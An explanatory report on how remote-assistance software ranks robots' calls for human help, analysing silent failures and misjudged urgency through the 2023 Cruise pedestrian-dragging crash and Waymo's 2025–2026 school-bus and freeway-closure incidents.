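# Silent failures and misjudged urgency in software that ranks robots' calls for human help

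## How a robot's call for help is raised, ranked and answered

In remote assistance, a person called an operator helps a robot from a distance by answering its question, suggesting an action or, in some systems, driving it for a short stretch. Companies that run fleets of robotaxis, driverless trucks and warehouse robots use remote assistance for situations their software handles poorly, such as cones across a turning lane or a traffic light with no power. A help request is the message a robot sends to ask for a person's attention. The triage layer is the software and rules that decide which requests reach an operator, and in what order.

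One operator serves many robots. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), a post about the company's robotaxi service, reports about 70 operators on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or roughly 43 cars per operator. The real ratio, which Waymo treats as confidential, is probably fewer cars per operator, since some are parked or charging. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, put the fleet at 4,488 vehicles at the end of November.

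A company that paid one remote minder per robot would save little over paying drivers. *Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022), a study of how to share a few people among many robots, also cites earlier research showing that people tire easily and are bad at following many robots at once. The usual design therefore relies on the robot to ask for help.

Much of what the public knows about current practice comes from letters that seven companies wrote to US Senator Edward J. Markey in February and March 2026. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, wrote that its operators respond when a truck sends a trigger. Zoox wrote that its robotaxi operators are not involved until a request reaches them, and Waymo's operators do not watch any particular car. This saves a great deal of labour, but it probably leaves each vehicle unwatched until it requests help.

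### Advising a robot and driving it

Most companies strictly separate advice from remote driving, and so do the bodies that write the definitions. The British standards body BSI (2023) excludes driving and immediate safety-critical intervention from remote assistance. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) distinguishes a remote assistant, who gives information or advice so that a trip can continue, from a remote driver, who steers, brakes or accelerates in real time.

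Some companies let remote operators move the vehicle. According to Tesla's letter, an operator can take direct control as a last resort, at 2 mph or less, and then drive at up to 10 mph. The newsletter Changing Lanes reports that operators at the Chinese robotaxi companies Baidu Apollo Go and WeRide can also drive the vehicles. Waymo has a tool that lets a specially trained operator prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 mph, though as of February 2026 nobody had used it outside training.

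Timing explains much of the difference between remote driving and remote advice. A remote driver needs a picture of the road that is only a fraction of a second old, while an adviser can work more slowly because the vehicle's own software keeps driving. Waymo reports a median one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds to its US centres and 250 to those abroad, but a person also needs time to look and choose, so an answer takes seconds. Waymo states in its letter that help requests are not meant for avoiding collisions in real time. Remote assistance can therefore catch only dangers that take some seconds or minutes to unfold, which excludes a child running into the road, however well the requests are ranked.

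### From trigger to answer

Motional, another robotaxi company, described an ordinary case to the senator. A car arrives at a pickup area with unusual traffic controls. Its software detects that the scene is unusual, stops the car and sends a request for help.

A robot's software must detect a problem before a request for help can be sent, ranked or answered. The industry guide AVSC (2023) uses the word "triggers" for the conditions that lead a vehicle to request help. If a car's software reads a closed lane as open, the car drives in, nothing in its data looks wrong, and no operator is alerted. This is a silent failure, in which a robot does something wrong or dangerous but sends no request because its software detects no problem.

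A common cause of silent failures is distribution shift, which happens when conditions change from those a model was built or tuned on. Suppose the makers of a warehouse arm tuned its grasp check on cardboard boxes. If the fingers stop before they close fully, the software registers a successful grasp, and with boxes it is nearly always right. Then the warehouse starts to stock soft plastic pouches. The fingers close on a fold of film and stop short in the same way, but the pouch slips out as the arm rises. Because the grasp check passed, the software logs a successful pick and sends no request for help, and the arm moves on to the next item.

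A robot can also cause the shift itself. Hoque and colleagues explain that a policy (the program that turns what a robot senses into actions) trained only on recorded human demonstrations makes small errors, which add up until the robot is in a position that no demonstrator visited.

If the software registers a problem, it sends the operator information to judge. Motional's car sends context and a proposed plan, which the operator can approve or replace, for instance with two lane changes around a blockage. Waymo's operators check the car's cameras and sensors from their computers, and the car's software can send them multiple-choice questions, according to the Arizona broadcaster ABC15. They can also mark a lane as closed, ask the car to use a particular lane or propose a path, according to the company post quoted in The Autopian's *A Lot Of The Reactions To Waymo AVs Using Human Intervention*.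 Not every request signals trouble, since Waymo's cars may ask for more context even when the software could proceed with confidence, and some requests are only about whether the cabin is clean.

### Ranking

Less is public about what happens once a request reaches the triage layer. Waymo matches each request to a free operator with a certificate for that type of request, and reserves collisions and contact with police for a senior team in the United States. Tesla's internal software assigns operators to cars from a help request queue. Zoox tracks how busy its operators are, and under heavy load it moves sessions between centres or makes fewer robotaxis available. None of the seven companies told the senator how it orders two requests that arrive together, or whether it gives requests an urgency score, meaning a number or category that sets their place in the queue. Waymo's request types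 may work as a coarse urgency score in practice, but that is an inference.

In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith divides the handling of requests for help into assessing, triaging, queuing, assigning and reassigning them. He calls the industry's systems for doing this inadequate when requests outnumber the people available. He says he has observed this, but he labels the passage as speculation and gives no data.

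Research systems are easier to inspect. In Fleet-DAgger, the program gives every robot a priority score at every time step, based on the robot's current state and its policy. It sorts the fleet by score and sends the next free person to the highest-scoring robot that nobody is helping. A robot with a score of zero gets no help even if a person is idle. The score can draw on several signals:

- whether the robot is already stuck or has fallen
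- how much several copies of its neural network disagree about the next action, which serves as a measure of uncertainty
- the estimated chance that it will soon get stuck or fall

With 100 simulated robots, the preferred scheme earned up to 8.8 times as much task reward per unit of human time as the alternatives, so the order in which robots get help clearly matters. For an initial period, the same scheme gives robots that have already broken down a priority of zero, because people teach the fleet more by guiding the ones that still work. That is sensible for training a fleet but would be a poor rule for robots on a street. A score ranks robots by whatever its designers chose to maximise, which need not be danger.

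Fleet-DAgger doesn't wait for a robot to ask for help, but this reduces silent failures only a little, if at all, because its scores depend on the robot's own state and on estimates from models that may never have been trained on the situation. If all the copies of the network make the same wrong prediction, the uncertainty signal stays low.

Misjudged urgency occurs when the triage layer rates a request as more or less pressing than the situation warrants. Overrating one request does harm too, because it delays others. Researchers have also trained urgency scores on operators' past choices, which brings its own problems. The queue changes over time, which is a problem for any fixed rule. About 90% of Motional's remote interactions concerned unusual static obstacles in 2022, but by March 2026 the share was about 6%. A score tuned on the 2022 queue would now be ranking mostly different requests,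 which is another case of distribution shift, here in the triage layer.

### Waiting and answering

A robot's behavior while it waits varies by company and situation. Waymo (2026) told California's utilities regulator in a filing that its cars treat a traffic light without power as a four-way stop but may ask an operator to confirm that it is safe to cross. The car then stays where it is until an operator handles the request, usually promptly. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* describes these checks as a precaution from the early days of the service.

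A score reflects the scene at the moment the triage layer computed it. A car waiting at a quiet junction may deserve a low score, but two minutes later a fire engine may be stuck behind it. Unless something triggers a new score, the car keeps its outdated score and its place in the queue. How quickly a wait becomes dangerous depends heavily on where the robot has stopped.

The companies mainly reply that waiting for an answer should be safe by design. Aurora requires that a truck be no less safe if nobody answers; it would, for example, pull off the freeway. Engineers call the end state a minimal risk condition, a stable stop that lowers the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not go on. Smith objects that the concept sets no minimum standard of safety, so a car that pauses in a live traffic lane, where a human driver would not, could still count as having reached one. Even if Aurora's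 trucks always meet the requirement, it protects against late answers but not against problems the software fails to register, since those would not prompt a truck to pull over.

The operator's answer can also be wrong. Operators can misread a scene, apply the wrong traffic rule, or answer a question about a street that has since changed. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, raises this last risk about slow connections. All seven companies replied that the vehicle would disregard dangerous advice. This is credible for physical obstacles, because a car whose sensors detect a cyclist in the proposed path can wait. It is less convincing when the request was about what something means, such as whether a hand-written sign closes a lane. The software requested help because it could not settle that point, so its ability to reject the answer adds little protection.

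Once the car proceeds, the request closes and the operator returns to the pool. The car's software resolves most of Waymo's requests before an operator replies. This is usually good, but the software could in principle resolve a request wrongly, and a justified request would then leave the queue while the danger remained.

### The chain as a product

For a danger that unfolds slowly enough for a person to help, the chance that remote assistance catches it is

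P(caught) = P(request sent) × P(ranked high enough) × P(answered in time) × P(answered correctly)

Each factor is conditional on the ones before it. P(answered correctly), for example, is the share of dangers that got a correct answer, counting only those where a request was raised, ranked high enough and answered in time. No outsider can fill in real values, because all seven companies refused to tell Markey's office even how often their operators intervene. The figures below are illustrative.

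| Factor | Error if it fails | Value | Dangers lost, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request sent | No request | 0.80 | 200 |
| Ranked high enough | Wrong score | 0.90 | 80 |
| Answered in time | Score out of date | 0.95 | 36 |
| Answered correctly | Wrong answer | 0.97 | about 21 |

The product is about 0.66, so about a third of the dangers are missed even though no single step looks terrible. Improving the ranking from 0.90 to 0.99 would raise the product only to about 0.73. Even perfect ranking would give only 0.74, because ranking cannot recover the fifth of dangers that never produced a request. Raising the request factor from 0.80 to 0.90, with the ranking still at 0.90, would give 0.75.

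The formula covers only one route to help. Tesla's riders can also ask for an operator themselves, and a request that fails once may succeed on a second try. The formula's values would also have to come from dangerous cases, because an operator who is right 97% of the time across a shift full of cleanliness checks may do much worse on a rare dangerous request.

A company looking at its own records could easily miss the largest loss. Waymo grades its operators on correctness and handling time, Motional looks at completed interactions and the time to connect and resolve a request, and Tesla audits a random sample of help request cases. All of these measures cover only requests that arrived. With the figures above, a company that checked every dangerous request in its queue would find that it had handled 83% of them properly, but it would find no sign there of the other 200 dangers.

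## The Cruise robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian, October 2023

On the night of October 2, 2023, a driverless robotaxi owned by Cruise, a company largely owned by General Motors, ran over a pedestrian in San Francisco. It stopped, then drove about 20 feet with her underneath it. Outsiders can rarely follow such an event from the sensors to the control room, but they can here because Cruise (2024) filed the law firm Quinn Emanuel's investigation report with California's utilities regulator, with an engineering analysis by the consultancy Exponent appended.

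Cruise commissioned both the Quinn Emanuel and Exponent reports, and blacked out large parts of Exponent's. Quinn Emanuel interviewed 88 people but excluded the cars' safety from its review, and Exponent relied on data that Cruise supplied. The Carnegie Mellon engineer Koopman (2024) merged the two sets of timelines in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, and advises readers to assume that both reports present Cruise as favourably as possible. The physical sequence is fairly certain because it rests on video and logged sensor data, but what particular people saw and understood that night is much less certain.

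### From the first impact to the final stop

The robotaxi and a Nissan with a human driver waited side by side at a red light on Market Street. Both pulled away on green while a woman was crossing the far side of the junction against her signal. She cleared the robotaxi's lane and paused in the Nissan's. The Nissan hit her at about 22 mph without braking, carried her for 1.7 seconds and threw her into the robotaxi's lane, and the driver fled.

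The pedestrian landed about 21 feet ahead of the robotaxi, 0.78 seconds before it reached her. The software commanded the brakes only 0.25 seconds before contact, which slowed the car by half a mile per hour. Exponent calculated that braking could have prevented the contact only if it had begun by the time she landed, and judged that a human driver would probably have hit her too.

Koopman stresses that the car could physically have stopped in time, but that would have required a reaction time of zero. His stronger complaint is that the software made no allowance for a collision, even though the paths it predicted for the Nissan and the woman were already consistent with one nearly five seconds before the robotaxi hit her. The car kept accelerating. Exponent also lists this lack of anticipation as a contributing factor.

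The rest took less than nine seconds.

| Seconds after the robotaxi hit her | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The front bumper strikes her at 18.6 mph, and the software registers a side impact |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her and triggers the anti-lock brakes |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over, reaching up to 7.7 mph |
| 3.8 | Traction control triggers because her body resists the car's movement |
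| Within 5 | Operators in Arizona connect to the car |
| 5.8 | A wheel-speed mismatch triggers a fault response |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest |

### Why the car moved again

Exponent traced the car's second movement to errors about where the woman was, which part of the car had hit her, and where the car was.

The software had tracked the pedestrian correctly for more than half a minute. It began to lose her within a second of the Nissan's impact, and last labelled her as a pedestrian 0.3 seconds before the robotaxi hit her. By then the lidars, which measure distance with laser light, had only her raised leg in view, bent toward the next lane.

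The collision detector worked out where the car had been hit from the tracked positions of nearby objects just before the impact. The faulty track put the woman beside the car, so the software recorded a side impact although the front bumper had struck her. Cruise's cars responded to a frontal collision of this kind by making an emergency stop and staying put. For a side impact, the software chose a milder response called an "outermost lane stop", in which the car pulled over to the edge of the road. Cruise redacted most of the rule that links a collision's features to a response, so outsiders can't check how it would have treated other cases.

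Even then the car did not need to move, because it had already stopped in the outermost lane. But its map mislabelled the lane's outer edge, so the software rejected the position and the car drove on to find another. With a correct map, the car would probably have stayed where it was despite the side-impact error. This is an inference, but it fits Exponent's conclusion that the side-impact error was the root cause and the map error a contributing factor.

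After a collision, Cruise's software treated anything other than a vehicle as a pedestrian, so losing the "pedestrian" label did not change its response. It responded as though the car had hit a person, but still pulled over because its data placed that person at the side of the car.

Pulling over after a minor collision is usually right, because a car stopped in a live lane at night may be hit again from behind and blocks buses and fire engines. Mathews (2024), in *In a single night, self-driving startup Cruise went from sizzling startup*, reports that San Francisco officials had complained repeatedly about disabled Cruise cars blocking traffic. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) describes the purpose of the post-collision manoeuvre as minimising safety risks and other disruption. This reasoning holds only if nobody is under the car. If someone is, every foot of movement can add to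 their injuries, which matters far more than a blocked lane.

Once they knew the facts, nobody at Cruise seems to have disputed that the car should have stayed still. Luu, a software engineer who published detailed notes on Quinn Emanuel's report, writes that Cruise met the federal road safety regulator the morning after the crash, and that someone there said moving is the last thing one would want to do with a pedestrian underneath. Those present disagree about whether a Cruise engineer or the regulator said it first, but they agree that the other side concurred.

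The car had other evidence that something was wrong. The anti-lock brakes and traction control had both triggered, and the woman's feet and lower legs were visible to a left side camera from the collision to the final stop. The software briefly detected the legs but did not classify or track them. The dragging was therefore a silent failure. The car reported a collision to remote assistance within seconds, but it sent no warning about a person underneath and did not wait for an answer before it moved.

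### The fault check that ended the movement

The car stopped after 20 feet because of a check on its own hardware. Cruise's software continuously monitored critical systems for malfunctions, and 5.8 seconds after impact, the left rear wheel's rotation differed too much from that of the other wheels. The software put the car into a "degraded state", Cruise's term for reduced driving ability after a malfunction, and commanded it to stop.

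According to the timeline entry quoted in The Autopian's *Internal Report Shows Cruise Didn't Think Its Robotaxi Dragging A Pedestrian* (2024), the diagnostic reported a failed wheel-speed sensor. Exponent found no sensor failure. The wheel was turning at a different speed because it was on the woman's leg. Cruise had programmed the car to travel up to 100 feet to find a place to stop, so the mistaken fault report may have kept it from dragging her another 80 feet.

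The check worked because it used wheel rotation, a different source of evidence from the tracker that had lost the pedestrian. Luck also played a part, because if her leg had lain clear of the wheel, the speeds might well have matched and the car would have kept going.

The car took three seconds to come to its final rest after the trigger, though Exponent calls the stop immediate. With firm but ordinary braking, at half the acceleration of gravity, a car doing 7.7 mph would have stopped in about 0.7 seconds. Koopman notes that Cruise itself defines the response as a gradual slowing, which fits the timing better.

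### What the operators saw and how Cruise rated it

Seconds after the collision, the car sent Cruise's operators in Scottsdale, Arizona, a low-resolution, three-second clip with sound. According to Koopman, they had a live connection within five seconds of impact. They then had at most a few seconds to understand the scene and intervene before the dragging ended, far less time than remote advice normally takes. Mathews also reports that the car had begun to pull over by the time the clip reached them.

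At 9:32 p.m., three minutes after the collision, the car sent a clearer 14-second clip. It showed the Nissan throwing the woman into the robotaxi's path but did not include the robotaxi's second movement, the pullover. Cruise staff worked from this clip for most of the night.

At least two operators apparently noticed more. A Cruise employee interviewed remote assistance staff on October 10 and 12. According to the interviewer's notes, one operator said that the pedestrian was "flung onto hood of AV" and that "you could see and hear the bumps", and another saw that the car "was already pulling over to the side". Quinn Emanuel could not test either account. Cruise had laid off both operators by the time the firm learned of them; one declined an interview and the other did not reply. One of the agents on duty that night told Mathews that nobody at Cruise had asked about the incident.

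The notes describe a person on the hood, bumps, and a car pulling over. That was plainly more than a minor collision, but neither operator is on record as saying that the car was dragging somebody. Koopman therefore goes a little too far in concluding from the notes that remote assistance seemed to know of the dragging almost at once.

Cruise's incident response team nevertheless labelled the crash "Sev-1", the company's category for minor collisions. The timeline in Quinn Emanuel's report, as both Koopman and Luu reproduce it, puts this rating at 9:49 p.m., 20 minutes after the impact. By then the control room had much better information than the first clip. At about 9:37, emergency crews had used the car's link to ask remote assistance staff to keep the car still while they freed the woman. At 9:40, firefighters were using heavy rescue tools to get her out.

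How the accident came to be rated Sev-1 is unclear. Quinn Emanuel writes that remote assistance had characterised it as a "minor collision", and Koopman takes this as the basis for the rating. But the meeting notes behind that passage, as Luu transcribes them, contain only the words "Detected as a minor collision", in an engineer's explanation of why the car moved. The car moved less than two seconds after impact, before any operator could have rated anything, so the phrase almost certainly describes how the car's own software classified the collision.

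If so, those notes are not evidence that an operator ever called the collision minor. The incident team may have adopted the software's label. One tracking error would then have led to both the wrong manoeuvre and the wrong rating, but this is a guess, and Koopman calls the rating unexplained.

A bystander called 911 at 9:31 p.m., so the misjudged urgency did not delay the rescue. Koopman found no sign that anyone at Cruise called. The rating did affect how many people at the company paid attention. About 20 employees joined the first response. At 11:31 p.m., two hours after the collision, Cruise raised the incident to "Sev-0", its category for a major incident with moderate to major injury or death, and paged up to 200 more.

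### Six hours to discover the dragging

Staff could not tell from the higher rating what the car had done. Cruise had a written playbook for Sev-0 incidents, but one employee told Quinn Emanuel that staff abandoned it as "too manually intensive". Discussion in the virtual war room turned almost entirely to news reports that blamed Cruise for the first collision. At 12:16 a.m. the communications team drafted a statement, which it apparently believed, that the car had come to a complete stop immediately after the impact.

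Evidence to the contrary already existed in several places.

| Evidence of the second movement | Available from | When Cruise staff took it up |
|---|---|---|
| Recording of the first remote assistance session | About 9:29 p.m. | 3:45 a.m. |
| Operators' own memories | About 9:29 p.m. | October 10 and 12 |
| Blood and skin on the road, seen by a contractor | 10:17 p.m. | Photographs in a company database by 2:23 a.m.; staff opened the incident's files from 5:11 a.m. |
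| Full 45-second video | 2:14 a.m. | 6:28 a.m. |

The contractor took more than 100 photographs and videos, and saw traces two to three car lengths behind the car's final position. Cruise told him to bring his phone in rather than post the images to the usual channel. He thought this was to protect the woman's privacy, but it also kept the most direct physical evidence from people trying to work out what had happened.

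Matt Wood, Cruise's director of systems integrity, went through data from the remote assistance centre. At 3:45 a.m. he posted in the war room that the car had stopped nearly level with the Nissan in the first session and then driven on another one or two car lengths. A colleague asked whether the pedestrian was under the car as it moved. Wood thought so, because the car's video moved vertically. The recording he used was from the first seconds after the collision, and Quinn Emanuel identified no other Cruise employee who had opened it by then.

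Wood had to infer all this although the full video had been ready for an hour and a half. The car had marked the collision footage as high priority, so the footage finished uploading first, at 2:14 a.m. But Cruise's system notified staff only when all of the car's data had arrived, at 6:28 a.m., so the priority label didn't get the video to anyone sooner.

Claims Journal (2024) reported that a separate dispute over what Cruise told regulators about the dragging contributed to the suspension of its California driverless permit and led to a $112,500 state penalty.

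### Koopman's criticism, Cruise's account and the recall

Koopman mainly objects that the car moved again a twentieth of a second after it stopped, too soon for anyone to intervene. He thinks a car that has detected a collision should wait briefly for remote assistance, and should not move until its software can locate every nearby pedestrian, including anyone underneath. He speculates that criticism of stranded robotaxis may have pushed Cruise toward the faster response, but he can't document this.

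Waiting would have blocked a lane for perhaps 10 or 20 seconds, given how quickly the operators connected. The Sev-1 rating is a reason to doubt that people at Cruise would have judged the scene correctly even then. But a rule that holds the car still requires less judgment from the operator than a rating does. If the operator is slow or confused, the car stays where it is, which would have been right on October 2. The rule would need exceptions for places where stopping is dangerous, such as railway crossings.

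Koopman also wants operators to alert emergency services whenever they suspect an injury, and wants companies to script and log what remote assistance staff pass to the incident team. This crash seems to support the second proposal especially well, since the control room had heard from the rescuers 12 minutes before the Sev-1 rating.

In the post that accompanied Quinn Emanuel's report, Cruise emphasised the hit-and-run driver and wrote that its own car "unavoidably" struck the woman, though it acknowledged the side-impact error and the dragging. Exponent wrote more cautiously that the collision may not have been avoidable. On the afternoon of October 3, Cruise's safety and engineering teams asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix. Chief executive Kyle Vogt and chief operating officer Gil West decided against it, and Vogt reportedly called the accident an "edge case". Cruise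 stopped its driverless cars nationwide on October 26, two days after California suspended its permit.

By then the company had estimated that the fault might cause a collision with a risk of serious injury once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven a little over five million miles, so the estimate implies that Cruise should have expected between 0.05 and 0.5 such collisions. One event isn't enough to establish the true rate, but it fits the more frequent end of the range better. Even at the lowest rate, a large fleet driving a million miles a week could expect one such collision about every two years, and at the highest rate, one every 10 weeks.

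In November 2023 Cruise recalled the collision detection software in 950 vehicles. According to Cruise's filing, the defect could appear after a collision with a pedestrian low on the ground in the car's path, and the updated software would have kept the car stationary on October 2. Cruise installed the update in its supervised test cars first and promised to install it in the driverless fleet before resuming service. The filing describes the remedy only as an update to collision detection and does not mention the mislabelled map, a pause for remote assistance, or any change to how operators' observations reached the people who rated the incident.

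## Robotaxis that passed school buses and entered road works, 2025 and 2026

Between August 2025 and November 2026, Waymo's robotaxis repeated the same few mistakes in several cities, whereas the Cruise crash involved one car on one night. The Waymo cars drove past school buses that had stopped for children, and into stretches of freeway that road crews had closed. Most of these were probably silent failures, but that is mainly an inference, because the public documents rarely mention remote assistance.

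### Who noticed the school bus passes

A US school bus that stops for children flashes red lights and swings out a stop sign on an arm. Every state requires traffic in both directions to stop for the bus on a two-lane road without a median, according to Education Week (2026), though the rules for wider roads vary.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, opened an investigation on October 17, 2025 after a media report from Atlanta. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), a Waymo came out of a side street beside a stopped bus on September 22 and halted. It then drove around the front of the bus and down its far side, passing the extended stop arm, while students were getting off. NHTSA thought similar earlier incidents were likely because the fleet was covering about two million miles a week.

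Austin's school district had installed cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024, School Transportation News reported. The Atlanta case prompted the district to review the footage, and its police found the passes there. Travis Pickford, the assistant chief of the district's police, said in FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* that no bus driver had reported a Waymo.

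Pickford explained the procedure in FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*. The cameras' software flags possible violations, staff at the contractor BusPatrol filter them, and district police decide which ones to cite. None of these steps uses data from the car, so they can find errors that the car's software never detected.

The district had counted 19 passes by November 20. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* dates the footage from August 19, the first day of school, to November 14. Austin ISD's letter to Waymo, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), gives an average of 1.5 a week. One car drove on moments after a student crossed in front of it, while the student was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the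 streets while children travel to and from school, about eight hours each day. Waymo declined, and Pickford said the company disagreed with the district's assessment of the risk.

The cameras are a slow check. The district's lawyers learned of three of the 19 passes only after November 18, at least four days after they happened. The cameras can still lead to a correction across a whole fleet, but they can't stop a car that is about to pass a bus.

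Waymo noticed some passes too. According to its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), its field monitoring identified a car that slowed to 5 mph for a bus on September 22 and then drove on. The date matches the Atlanta pass, but the filing gives no location. Waymo's engineers found the cause in October while analysing a rise in such events. The filing doesn't state what first drew attention to the rise. Citations relating to the fault had begun by September 25, so outside complaints may have helped Waymo find the problem, or its fleet review may have found it independently.

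### Why the cars stopped and then drove on

Waymo's software includes features that keep its cars from holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. A release dated August 20 changed how the software predicts what other road users will do next, and it reached most of the fleet in mid-September. With the new predictions, a car that had yielded to a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and moved to get out of the way.

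The cars had therefore detected the bus and had usually begun to respond correctly, but they wrongly predicted what it would do next. The older features for getting out of the way had not caused this behavior before. Those features now received different predictions from the ones they had worked with, which looks like a distribution shift that Waymo created by updating another part of its software. As with Cruise's pullover, a manoeuvre that is sensible in most traffic became dangerous in one setting.

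A car in this state is unlikely to request help. A runtime monitor, a program that checks a robot for signs of failure, would probably have missed the problem too if it checked only for uncertainty about what the cameras showed.

The recall filing does not mention remote assistance. In December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) what part operators play around stopped buses, when the car requested help in each incident, and how Waymo first learned of it. Without the answers, outsiders can't tell how many of the passes were silent failures.

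### How many passes came after the fix

Waymo installed corrected software in all 3,067 affected vehicles between November 5 and November 17, 2025. The district complained that five of the 19 school bus passes it recorded came after a November 5 letter in which Waymo offered reassurance about the updates. This is weak evidence that the fix failed, because installation only began that day and some of the five cars may still have had the old software.

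The later passes matter more. On December 1 a Waymo passed a bus that had been flashing its red lights for nearly a minute, according to the complaint quoted in FOX Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars*. On December 19 another drove through an opposing lane as a child prepared to cross to a waiting bus. School Transportation News reported that the district's total had reached 24 by mid-January, so five passes apparently came after the fix was complete. Talk 1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports another on March 25, 2026.

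Five passes in about eight weeks is roughly 0.6 a week, down from 1.5 before. That suggests the fix only partly worked, though the second period included a winter break and the number of buses the cars met is unknown. The problem may have persisted because the recall addressed only one cause. Waymo linked 12 citations to the defect, while Austin alone had recorded 19 passes by then. Some of the other passes may have had a different cause, or may not have been matched to a citation when Waymo filed.

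In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, a new inquiry into whether the remedy was adequate, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had finished the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted* (2026) reports that the total is hidden.

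The rate of incidents may have fallen after the fix, even though most of the cases came afterwards, because the faulty release had been in wide use for only about two months before the fix was complete, while NHTSA could count later incidents for much longer. But the cases do show that the problem continued after the fix. Waymo says it has received no citations since March. That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a pass leads to a citation only if a camera or a police officer records it.

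### The pass in which the car asked for help

In one of the passes after the fix, the robotaxi called for human help. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, describes the sequence of events in a preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

Just before 8 a.m. on January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo was driving east on East Oltorf Street in Austin, an undivided road with two through-lanes each way. A bus facing the other way had stopped to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car went by on the Waymo's right. An operator in Novi, Michigan, answered "No",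 and the Waymo drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. The car behind it followed, and nobody was hit.

In this case, only the operator's answer was wrong. The software detected uncertainty, stopped the car and sent the right question to the operator, who answered while the car was still waiting. A company that measured its operators by how quickly they close requests could have logged this one as a success.

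The NTSB has not determined a probable cause. Its preliminary report doesn't describe what was on the operator's screen or how long the operator looked at it. The passing cars may have briefly hidden the stop arms or made it look as if the bus was not signalling, but that is a guess. Both arms were on the side of the bus nearer the Waymo, so the car's cameras should have had them in view for at least part of the wait.

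The wrong "no" sent an empty car past children who were boarding, whereas a wrong "yes" would only have kept it waiting a little longer. Yet one person's reply was enough to release the car. The car could reject dangerous advice, but that gave no protection here, probably because the reply answered the very question it had asked. Having a second operator confirm every "no" would be a small burden at a school bus, though both operators would be looking at the same pictures.

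The exchange also makes silent failures harder to count. If an operator approved one pass after the fix, operators may have approved others too.

### Driving into freeway closures

The freeway cases began in Phoenix. Waymo's second recall filing, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (NHTSA, 2026), describes six events there in April 2026 and seven cars that entered closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area on one day in May. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports the cases from November.

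| Date in 2026 | Place | What the cars did | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 11 and 19 | Phoenix | Drove past ramp closure signs into planned work zones (six events) | Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had changed its procedures |
| May 18 | San Francisco Bay Area | Drove between cones into lanes with active construction (seven cars) | New freeway restrictions, then a recall of 3,871 vehicles |
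| Shortly before November 11 | Route 101 near Burlingame | Entered an active closure (three cars) | California's freeway restriction |
| Shortly before November 11 | Bay Area freeway | Appeared to try to bypass a police traffic break (one car) | Contributed to the same restriction |

Waymo says in its filing that the software failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. It doesn't name those hazards. The second cause resembles the school bus fault, in which a reasonable aim (keeping out of a bus's way) overrode a more important one.

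In a May 19 post quoted by SFist (2026), passenger Elliot Slade wrote that his Waymo had accelerated to highway speed among construction trucks on a closed freeway, with police in pursuit, and that he "felt utterly helpless". This is one frightened rider's account, but the date fits, and Waymo itself said the defect involved cars entering construction zones and driving through them at speed. The software had presumably classified the closed lanes as open road.

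The filing does not state whether any of these cars asked for help. It lists more remote assistance capability for cars that have entered a freeway construction zone among the changes Waymo made, so operators could probably do less for such a car in May than after the change.

The new capability helps only if something alerts the operator. Another change, which depends less on a person, makes the car slow down when its software detects that it *may* be in a construction zone. This makes the car safer even when the signs are too weak to trigger a help request, but it doesn't help if the software detects no signs of a construction zone.

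### California's restriction of November 11, 2026

Waymo began to return to the freeways on June 25. The incidents involving the three cars on Route 101 and the traffic break happened less than five months later. In a traffic break, a patrol car slows or holds back all the traffic behind it. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* lists the freeways as Route 101 and Interstate 280, which places the traffic break on Interstate 280.

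The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways starting November 11. The order covers Waymo's permits for public service and driverless testing, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). Jonathan Groveman, a DMV spokesperson, told KQED that the department had found an "imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars kept entering zones where people were working. He said the new incidents came after the restrictions and corrective steps that followed May 18. The ban will remain until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem.

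Waymo responded by pausing freeway driving nationwide. It had offered freeway trips in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). Three of the five, Phoenix, Miami and Austin, are outside California's authority, which suggests that Waymo did not think the fault was limited to California's roads.

Groveman did not mention remote assistance in the quoted statements. The three cars near Burlingame may have entered the road works without requesting help, or they may have requested it and an operator answered too late or wrongly. Given the causes that Waymo reported in the summer, a silent failure seems the most likely explanation, but nobody has documented one.

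### A blind spot shared by a fleet

Human drivers also miss closures and stopped buses, but mostly for reasons that vary from driver to driver, such as fatigue or looking at a phone. Waymo's cars largely run the same software, and in both recall filings the company estimated that 100% of the recalled vehicles had the defect. If that software misreads a certain arrangement of cones, nearly every car that encounters it will make the same mistake.

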